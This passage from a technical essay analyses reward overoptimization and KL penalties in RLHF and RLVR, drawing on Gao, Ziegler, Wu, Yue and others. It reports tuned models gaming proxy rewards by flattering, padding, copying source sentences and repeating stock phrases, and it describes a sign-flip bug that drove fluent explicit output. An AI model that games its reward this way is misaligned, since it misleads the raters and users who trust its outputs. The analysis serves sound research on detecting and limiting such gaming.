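A phrase can also recur across answers without repeating within any one of them. Ziegler and colleagues tuned a model on human ratings to write cheerful continuations, with a target KL divergence of 10 nats. They print three random continuations of a scene in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station. Somebody smiles in all three, as in "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them", but in none of the three from the untuned model. Raters preferred the tuned model 88% of the time, so this was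 not a failure. But if 5% of the untuned model's continuations had contained a smile, putting one in every continuation would have required a KL divergence of only 3 nats, and no single passage would have looked odd.

Padding adds little KL divergence for a different reason. Tokens add nothing where the tuned model's probabilities match the reference model's, so a rambling answer adds only the divergence needed to keep it from stopping. If the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, continuing for 500 more tokens adds −500 × log 0.99, or about 5 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

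Some evidence suggests that tuning exploits length early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, under DPO and related methods, smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. The KL budget result is what one would expect if length is among the ways to gain reward that require the least KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but didn't stop quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

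Fluent text that pleases raters, such as flattery, is the hardest to recognize because the reference model readily writes such text. RLHF Book describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In early summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the tuned models mostly copied, taking 98% of the sentences in their news summaries and 71% in their Reddit summaries straight from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The untuned model already copied some of the time, so tuning only had to make copying more frequent.

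(Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the untuned model.)

Fluent text is not evidence that the reward is right, either. During the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also changed the KL term in a way that kept the text close to natural language. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the sign reversed, the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

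### Measuring the decline

Measuring when tuning stops helping requires knowing the true quality of many thousands of outputs. In ordinary RLHF, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people judge the outputs, and having them rate every stage of tuning would be expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always favoring the one it scored higher. They used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

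They compared two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference model depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty except in one set of runs.

The proxy score kept climbing under both methods, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's gain to a curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, with fitted constants a and b. (They write α and β for these, but their β isn't a penalty coefficient.)

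best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance or four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 3 nats (n ≈ 55), quality would return to its starting level at 12 nats (n ≈ 440,000). For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

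Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. They have less confidence in the reinforcement learning curve near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later reported that the same curve fitted DPO and related methods. With GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold model, the curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

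Larger proxies made b smaller, so quality peaked at a higher level and at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, where the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with variances V and N. Gao and colleagues prove that an output whose proxy score is x above the mean has an expected gold score x × V/(V + N) above the mean. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in gold score. Under the tilted optimum, the mean proxy score rises by (V + N)/β and the mean gold score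 by V/β, so this kind of noise wastes some of the KL divergence but never lowers the mean gold score.

The term with b therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues think it mainly reflects outputs unlike those the proxy was trained to score. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### What the penalty changed

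In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as without a penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early.

At the same KL divergence, however, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one. This fits the theory, since no other distribution with the same KL divergence earns more proxy reward than the tilted optimum. A penalty that brings training closer to that optimum should raise the proxy score at a given divergence, even if the extra score doesn't reflect real quality, which was the case here. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy,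 which may have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

The math results from Ackermann and colleagues, where accuracy was 55.5% with a penalty and 1.9% without one, are consistent with this. The run without a penalty continued far past its peak, and stopping it early might have preserved much of the accuracy. The experiments show that a penalty can prevent a collapse, but not whether it gives a better model than stopping at the right time.

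The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It can share mistakes with the proxies, and the experiment can't detect those.

### Declines within the reference model's own samples

Every best-of-n output is a sample from the reference model, so the decline in best-of-n quality doesn't require text from outside that model's ordinary range. The method also has its own amplification bound, a factor of n. The chosen response can belong to an event only if at least one of the n samples does, and the chance of that is at most n times the event's reference probability. If a bad habit appears in 10% of best-of-1,000 outputs, it must appear in at least 1 in 10,000 ordinary samples.

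Gao and colleagues print the choices of a small proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples drawn | Chosen answer, shortened | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, with advice on buying clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

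None of these answers is gibberish. The tornado answer, "a swirling cloud of swirling air", is grammatical, and the reference model wrote it without any reward. Its surprisal per token may not have been unusual, so a filter for improbable text would probably have let it through. The gold scores don't follow a neat curve on a single question, and here the pothole gets a higher gold score than the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The rise and fall are clear only in averages over many questions.

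In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) applied the tilted optimum directly to samples instead of training a policy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed reference model, weighted each response in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is the proxy score, and calculated the weighted average of the gold scores. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They also ran best-of-n on the same responses.

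The experiments varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, and tilting and best-of-n gave nearly the same result. For tilting with the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.1% of the variation, compared with 79.5% for the square root of M and 56.4% for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 98.8%, and the square root of log M fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fits were somewhat looser but the pattern held.

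Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the relation between reward and drift from the earlier Gaussian case, but here it limits real quality. The part with M is a second ceiling, set by the amount of data. With p = 1, the second ceiling becomes the lower of the two at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 37%, and divergence past the point where the data ceiling applies doesn't raise the limit.

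The normal distribution only approximates the gold scores. Aouad and colleagues plotted these scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The scaling pattern appeared despite this skew.

Tilting a fixed set of samples imposes two limits that the true tilted optimum doesn't have, and they matter more for judging a weak penalty. No response can become more than 8,192 times as likely as it was among the samples, and the KL divergence from the sample distribution can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the response with the highest proxy score, and the tilt becomes best-of-8,192.

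The earlier exploit, with a reference probability of 10^-9 and a reward advantage of 2, has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of appearing among 8,192 samples. At β = 0.05, the tilted samples would therefore almost certainly consist of good answers, while the true optimum would consist almost entirely of exploits. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty when they estimated the optimum by reweighting samples, and could do so only at smaller KL divergences. Such experiments give good evidence about failures among common outputs but very little about rare ones.

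### What to log during training

Flattery, padding, repetition and gibberish can all raise the training reward, so a rising reward does not show that training is going well. RLHF Book describes the usual pattern as a training reward that keeps climbing while evaluations on other tasks peak and then decline. The most useful record is therefore a plot of the reward against an independent rating of the same outputs, taken at regular intervals on a fixed set of prompts. The rating could come from an exact check, people, or a reward model trained on different data.

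Some gap between the proxy score and real quality is normal. In the example with equal variances, real quality rises half as fast as the proxy score. The warning sign is an independent rating that falls while the reward still rises. Small drops may be due to chance, since a win rate near 50% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The raters must also be independent of the model's training. Ziegler and colleagues call it dangerous to have the people who supplied a model's training labels also evaluate it. Such a test shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, and the copied summaries would have scored very well on it.

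The second quantity to record is the total KL divergence per response, estimated by averaging the log amplification factor over sampled responses. The value of β can't replace this measurement, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Dividing the total by response length can make an exploit that needs little divergence, such as the silent teacher's, look negligible.

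The log should include the largest values for single responses as well as the average, since the average can be low even when a few texts are enormously amplified. Even without such outliers, a low divergence does not rule out a problem. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so a safe level for one method is a poor guide to a safe level for another.

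The reference model's surprisal per token helps distinguish kinds of bad text, because it can be unusually high or unusually low. Suppose ordinary answers average 0.4 nats per token. Incoherent text might average 10, while a phrase repeated in a loop might fall to 0.02. An alarm set only for improbable text would miss the loop. Padding and flattery may stay close to 0.4, so a normal value doesn't rule them out.

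An average over a long answer can hide a short burst of nonsense. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, fifty tokens of brackets and tags at 10 nats each raise the average only from 0.4 to 0.88, but the highest average over any 50 consecutive tokens would rise to 10. The baseline should be the reference model's own answers to the same prompt, since some tasks call for less predictable text than others.

Two measurements help detect repetition. One is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once within a response, which catches loops. The other compares how often a phrase appears across responses before and after tuning, which catches stock details such as the smiling constables. A phrase that goes from 2% of responses to 60% has become 30 times as common, an increase of 3.4 nats. Korbak and colleagues list falling entropy as another symptom of collapse, along with repetition and rising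 perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token). They cite cases in translation, story generation, dialogue and code. For tasks with a source text, such as summarization, the share of sentences copied from it is also worth logging.

Length is the easiest quantity to record but also the easiest to misread, because longer responses are not necessarily padded. One of the reasoning models in an earlier table wrote answers nearly six times as long after tuning and solved more problems. To see whether extra length is padding, one can compare tuned and untuned responses of similar length. If the tuned model's advantage in reward disappears, it probably came from longer responses. If the independent ratings did not improve either, the extra tokens were padding.

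## Test a trained model against the bound

The amplification bound describes the tilted optimum, but a trained policy can differ from that optimum because developers stop training early and the model learns only from outputs it samples. Each update also changes weights that the network uses for every prompt, so it shifts the probabilities of texts that never received a reward. A trained policy may therefore amplify one event by more than exp(Δ/β) and hardly change another that earns the same reward. Testing a real model requires either a limit that holds for every policy or a prediction about the optimum that measurements could contradict.

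### A limit that needs only the measured drift

Let K be the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference model on a given prompt. If an event has probability p under the reference model and q under the trained policy, then

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

To prove this, split the sum that defines K into texts inside the event and texts outside it. The terms inside add up to q log(q/p), plus q times the KL divergence between the two models' outputs within the event. That second part is never negative. The same reasoning applies outside the event, so

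K ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence for a choice with only two outcomes. Multiplying it out gives

K ≥ q log(1/p) + (1 − q) log(1/(1 − p)) − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, and H(q) is at most log 2. This leaves K ≥ q log(1/p) − log 2, which rearranges to the limit above.

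For an event with p = 10^-9, log(1/p) is 20.7. At K = 1 the trained policy can produce it at most 8% of the time (1.69/20.7), and at K = 10 at most 52% of the time (10.69/20.7). These limits can be calculated without β or the reward range, and they hold even if training didn't reach an optimum.

| Reference probability of the event | Limit at K = 1 | Limit at K = 10 | Limit at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
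| 10^-6 | 12% | 77% | None |
| 10^-9 | 8.2% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 10^-20 | 3.7% | 23% | 45% |
| e^-1000 | 0.17% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The limit falls slowly as events get rarer, because a policy can use all its divergence to make one extremely unlikely output more likely. The tilted optimum can't. At Δ/β = 10, its KL divergence is also at most 10, but it gives an event of reference probability 10^-20 a probability of at most about 2 × 10^-16, while an arbitrary policy with the same divergence limit can give it up to 23%. Measured drift can therefore show that a rare behavior has not become the model's usual output, but not that it will never appear.

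When K is small, the log 2 term makes the formula's limit too loose. At K = 0, the limit for an event with p = 10^-9 is 3.3%, although an unchanged model still produces the event once in a billion outputs. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically fixes this. At K = 1, it lowers the limit for the same event from 8.2% to 5.9%.

The formula also gives a lower bound on a behavior's probability under the reference model. If the tuned model shows the behavior with frequency q, that probability was at least exp(−(K + log 2)/q). A behavior that appears in half the outputs at K = 10 must have had a reference probability of at least 5 × 10^-10, the figure given earlier for the silent teacher. Someone who finds a surprising behavior after tuning can therefore bound how rare it was before tuning, without sampling the reference model.

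K must be the total divergence per response. If a tuned model diverges by 0.002 nats per token and writes 5,000 tokens per response, K is 10 and the limit for p = 10^-9 is 52%. Entering the per-token figure of 0.002 as K would incorrectly give 3.4%.

The formula is linear in K, so if the event's reference probability is at most p on every prompt, the average K over prompts limits the event's average frequency. But an average of 1 nat over 100 prompts could come from 100 nats on one prompt and none on the others, and the event might occur every time on that one prompt. An estimate of K from samples can also be too low. In the earlier example of a policy with a divergence of about 1 nat, nearly all of the divergence came from a text that appeared once in 1,000 outputs, and a sample of 500 responses would miss that text 61% of the time.

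### What the optimum allows and what sampling finds

At β = 0.04, the tilted optimum from the earlier worked case produces an event of reference probability 10^-10 in 88% of its outputs. In a training run of a million rollouts, each with a 10^-10 chance of producing the event, the chance of sampling it would be 1 in 10,000. So a penalty can be weak enough to allow a behavior that training will almost surely never sample.

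Real runs draw far fewer rollouts for any one problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts for each. If every step used one batch, 450 steps gave each problem about 230 rollouts. A correct answer with probability 1 in 1,000 per rollout would have had a 21% chance of appearing at least once. Under GRPO, if all eight rollouts in a group fail, they earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no learning signal.

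Partial reward can still lead a model to such an event. Suppose the event of probability 10^-10 consists of ten independent steps, each with probability 0.1, and the reward pays 0.1 for each correct step. About 65% of rollouts then contain at least one correct step, so every batch includes rewarded rollouts to learn from. At β = 0.04, the tilt multiplies the odds of each step by exp(2.5), or 12.2, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.575. All ten steps are then correct in 0.4% of rollouts.

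That is much less than 88%, although Δ is 1 in both cases, because the partial reward also gives credit for incomplete work. But an event that occurs once in 250 outputs is easy to sample. If the developer now rewards only the complete sequence, with the same reference model and β, training can find that sequence and raise its probability toward 88%. The steps don't change the ceiling for that final reward, but they make it possible for training to approach it.

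*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that RLVR can work like this. Training on sub-tasks that the model can already solve lets it build longer chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. If the sub-tasks are separate prompts, the formula for the full problem's reward doesn't describe the result, and the measured K is the limit that still applies.

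Small improvements in each step can also compound. If a puzzle needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it solves the puzzle about once in 1,250 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in about two of every three attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why a tuned model sometimes solves puzzles that its base model almost never does. They also suggest that the tuned model may follow the required answer format more reliably.

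### Why the exact tilt cannot lose a question

Researchers usually measure what a model can solve by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability c, pass@k is 1 − (1 − c)^k. With a 0/1 reward, the tilted optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is greater than 1. The success rate therefore never falls, and neither does pass@k for any k, as Wu and colleagues also prove. If a tuned model has really become less likely to solve a question, training didn't produce the tilted optimum for that question, whatever β is.

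The result depends on the reward being exactly the check used in the test. Adding a formatting term to the reward can invalidate the result, because the tilt may then favor a neat wrong answer over an untidy right one. The question must also have been part of training, since the objective contains no reward for other questions. The attempts must be sampled directly from the two models' distributions, without changing the temperature or discarding tokens.

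### Questions kept, gained and lost

For each question, Wu and colleagues sampled a tuned model and its reference model the same number of times and recorded whether each model gave at least one answer that passed the check. They used six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500 and the AIME competitions, as well as tests of factual questions, science, logic, language and programming.

The researchers drew 8,192 answers per mathematics question and 2,048 per question on the other tests from the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They drew half as many from the 14-billion-parameter models. They tested OLMo only on mathematics, with 256 answers per question.

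The first four columns of numbers below come from the paper. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows how many standard deviations the losses lie above an even split between gains and losses. We would expect an even split if tuning had left every question's success rate unchanged.

| Tuned model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved | Excess of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
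| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 9.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 8.5 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 5.7 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 2.7 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 1.5 |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 0.4 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. The difference could easily be chance in the last three rows, but not for ProRL or Skywork. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 questions its reference model had solved, and gained 48. Its predecessor, v1, was more accurate than the reference model on single attempts, averaging 65% on five mathematics benchmarks compared with 55%.

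One lost question is weak evidence. If a question has a success rate of 1 in 8,192 under both models, the reference model finds an answer 63% of the time and the tuned model misses 37% of the time, so the question looks lost in 23% of comparisons. If tuning had raised the success rate tenfold, as a tilt at a modest Δ/β would, the tuned model would miss only once in about 22,000 comparisons. The totals are therefore much further from the tilted optimum's prediction than from an even split.

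Some losses were too large for sampling noise to explain. Wu and colleagues ran a separate comparison, not included in the table, on Reasoning Gym puzzles. On puzzles about powers of numbers, the reference model solved every question within 32 attempts. ProRL reached 90% within 8 attempts and was still at 90% after 1,024. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL got 28% right on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the reference model. With more attempts, ProRL levelled off at 30%, while the reference model reached 40%.

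Lucky guesses may account for part of the reference model's lead. A model that varies its wrong answers will sometimes hit the right one by accident, and tuning reduced that variety. Over 32 attempts per question, the entropy of the final answers was 1.30 nats for the reference model and 0.66 for ProRL. The exact tilt would preserve lucky guesses too, because they pass the check. Losing them is therefore a departure from the optimum, but it doesn't show a loss of reasoning ability.

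Programming problems are harder to pass by guessing. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 11 questions and lost 24, so losses exceeded gains by 2.2 standard deviations. The difference is in the same direction as in the totals, but it is much weaker evidence.

Decoding settings can make a small change in probability look like a complete loss. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose a model with these settings chooses between two openings for its answer, and the sampler applies the temperature first, as is usual. An opening with a probability of 15% then appears in 5% of samples, but one with a probability of 14% never appears, because the more common opening alone exceeds 95% of the adjusted probability. If only the rarer opening leads to a right answer, this drop of one percentage point takes the model from solving the question in 5% of samples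 to never solving it.

Scoring fixed solutions with the full softmax avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on what a sampler cuts off. Wu and colleagues did this with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 questions that only the reference model had solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 under the reference model to 2.12 under ProRL, so their log-probability fell by 0.22 nats per token. On the few questions that only ProRL had solved, the solutions became more probable. Other correct solutions could have changed differently.

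Supervised fine-tuning lost fewer questions than reward tuning when both started from the same reference model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and drew 256 answers per question. On OlympiadBench, supervised fine-tuning gained 49 questions and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. DAPO was often better with few attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36%, but with 256 attempts DAPO scored 55% and supervised fine-tuning scored 67%.

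### Losses on the training problems themselves

Wu and colleagues' benchmarks mostly contain questions the models didn't train on, so the no-loss result applies to them only loosely. Yue and colleagues also measured pass@k on their 2,000 training problems. The first row below shows the untuned model, and the other rows show stages of one GRPO run.

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, test problems |
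|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model was solving about 58 fewer of its training problems. The run had no KL penalty, but that can't explain the loss, because without a penalty the best policies for a 0/1 reward answer every training problem correctly. The loss must come from the training process, except for any part due to sampling noise or the decoding settings, which were the same as those of Wu and colleagues.

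Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Tuned models solved more problems when given few attempts, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. For one pair of models tested on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the tuned model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a similar comparison on programming problems, the tuned model failed to solve four that the base model solved, and solved one that the base model did not.

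They also checked some alternative explanations. For the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved, they read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the tuned model for 23 of 25, so luck explains few of those correct answers. Luck mattered more on AIME, where the base model had a valid solution for five of six problems and the tuned model for four of six. When they raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the tuned model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

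Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. With a 0/1 reward, this penalty allows 1,000 nats of amplification, so the optimum would still answer nearly every problem the base model could solve at all. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped somewhat, as one would expect if limited sampling is part of the cause, but that run was also shorter.

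Yue and colleagues found that the RLVR runs they tested reduced the number of problems solved within a few hundred attempts. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that the abilities of current RLVR models are bounded by those of their base models. Since 256 failures show only that a success rate is probably below about 1%, pass@256 can't distinguish a problem that tuning would need 5 nats to bring within reach from one that would need 25.

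### How training from samples concentrates probability

The simplest training rule departs from the tilted optimum even without sampling noise. Consider a softmax model that chooses among three answers to one problem, two right and one wrong. A policy-gradient step changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

A common right answer therefore gains more than a rare one, whereas the tilt keeps their proportions the same.

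Suppose the two right answers start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, so the first makes up 60% of correct outputs. If training follows the exact gradient until the model is right 99% of the time, the first answer's share rises to 92%. Under the tilted optimum with the same success rate, its share would still be 60%.

Penalizing wrong answers can add to this concentration. Peng and colleagues show that penalizing a wrong token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most unless it was the one penalized. In a toy problem with three successive choices and six rewarded sequences, GRPO ended up producing only one of the six. Their own method, which spreads part of the update over several likely tokens, kept all six at full accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised average pass@256 by 4.1 points over the base model, so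 RLVR doesn't have to lose coverage.

A tuned model that has lost alternative methods can still solve a question if the method it favors works. It loses the question when it favors an opening that training reinforced on other questions but that fails on this one. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested where in a solution the narrowing occurs, using Countdown-style arithmetic puzzles. The tuned model's probabilities shifted 11 to 16 times as much at the opening choice as in the steps that followed, and the model could still complete the neglected solutions once it had started them. Changes aimed at the opening restored up to 38% of the lost range of solutions without lowering pass@1. So at least some of the lost solutions are ones the model can still carry out but seldom starts.

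*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related explanation. With few samples, training can commit to the wrong one of two competing approaches to a problem. The paper recommends sharpening on easy prompts and preserving entropy on prompts at the edge of the model's ability.

### The case for expansion

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains a model for unusually long, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Its developers argue that this can expand what a model can do. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their case that ProRL produced solutions that sampling the base model alone did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model initially struggled. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL improved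 performance on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but leveled off on others.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The paper by Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, confirms some of ProRL's gains. On graph-coloring puzzles with 20 nodes, the base model solved none on the first attempt, while ProRL solved 88%. After 256 attempts, 71% of the puzzles still seemed beyond the base model, but after 4,096 attempts that fell to 10%. On boxnet, another puzzle, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts, though the base model caught up completely on nine other tasks.

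Gains like these are consistent with the amplification bound because, as shown earlier, an event too rare to appear in thousands of samples may need only about 12 nats to become common. ProRL also resets the reference model, which loosens the bound. But the gains do contradict the stronger claim that tuning can't bring anything new within practical reach.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. They followed individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

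Their explanation is that most updates can't improve pass@256. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 8 attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem only narrows the model's answers. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

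This experiment also weakens the argument that a model can't learn from a problem until it samples a right answer. Chen and colleagues give each failure a reward of −1, so even when all eight answers in a group fail, the model can learn to avoid them. Some of the probability taken from those answers may go to correct ones.

However, they overstate what a single success in eight rollouts shows when they treat it as proof that pass@256 is near 100%. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, but its pass@256 is only 23%. In a large training set, some successes will come from problems like this, where an update could still help a great deal.

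*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR improves behavior by changing the final output distribution and leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. That fits with reweighting, but it doesn't limit how many nats the output distribution can move. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that the learned representations hardly change, and that models improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems could help models solve new ones, but it also made them forget easy ones. Pass@k could rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgot little, while forgetting hid the gains on heavily trained subjects.

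Measurement choices add to the disagreement. Tu and colleagues found that some published gaps between tuned and base models shrank or disappeared when both had the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test. In their standardized runs, one 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score differed from the published score by 7.9 points. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even with 8,192 attempts per question, ProRL-1.5B-v1's 10-point deficit on AIME 2024 is a difference of three questions.

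## Set the penalty, or choose another limit

A developer who wants to keep a behavior below some probability δ can turn the amplification bound into a minimum penalty. For a behavior with reference probability p, solving the earlier condition p ≤ δ × exp(−Δ/β) for β gives

β ≥ Δ / ln(δ/p)

Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of 10^-9 and the developer wants its probability after tuning to stay below 10^-6. Then ln(δ/p) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so β must be at least 0.145 for a reward range of 1 and at least 0.58 for a range of 4.

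The rule has no solution when p is already above δ, because even an infinitely strong penalty leaves the behavior as common as it was before tuning. If p is an estimate, it should err on the high side. Allowing for an error of 2.8 nats, as in the earlier importance-sampling example, raises the minimum β in the first case from 0.145 to 0.24. If training has several stages, the sum of their Δ/β values must stay below ln(δ/p).

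Most of the published penalties discussed earlier are much weaker than this. With a 0/1 reward, β = 0.05 meets the same target only for exploits with a reference probability below 2 × 10^-15. The grade-school math runs by Ackermann and colleagues had a reward range of 5, so they would have needed β = 0.72 instead of 0.05. The recipes without a penalty can't meet the target. Ackermann and colleagues explain that developers drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result.

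A strong penalty is unpopular because, as the bound shows, it limits good behavior as much as bad. The table gives the minimum β, rounded up, for several values of δ/p. The last column shows how far the tilted optimum at that penalty can raise the success rate on a problem the reference model solves once in 10,000 attempts, if a correct answer earns the full reward range.

| δ/p | Minimum β for Δ = 1 | Minimum β for Δ = 4 | Success rate after tuning |
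|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.74 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 10^6 | 0.073 | 0.29 | 99% |
| 10^9 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 99.999% |

The penalty limits the wanted behavior more if that behavior accounts for only part of the reward range. Suppose Δ is 4 but a correct answer adds only 1 point. At β = 0.58, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 5.6, which raises a success rate of 10% to just 38%. Reward terms that matter little therefore make safe tuning less effective, because they widen Δ without helping the behavior the developer wants.

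### Limits that depend only on rank

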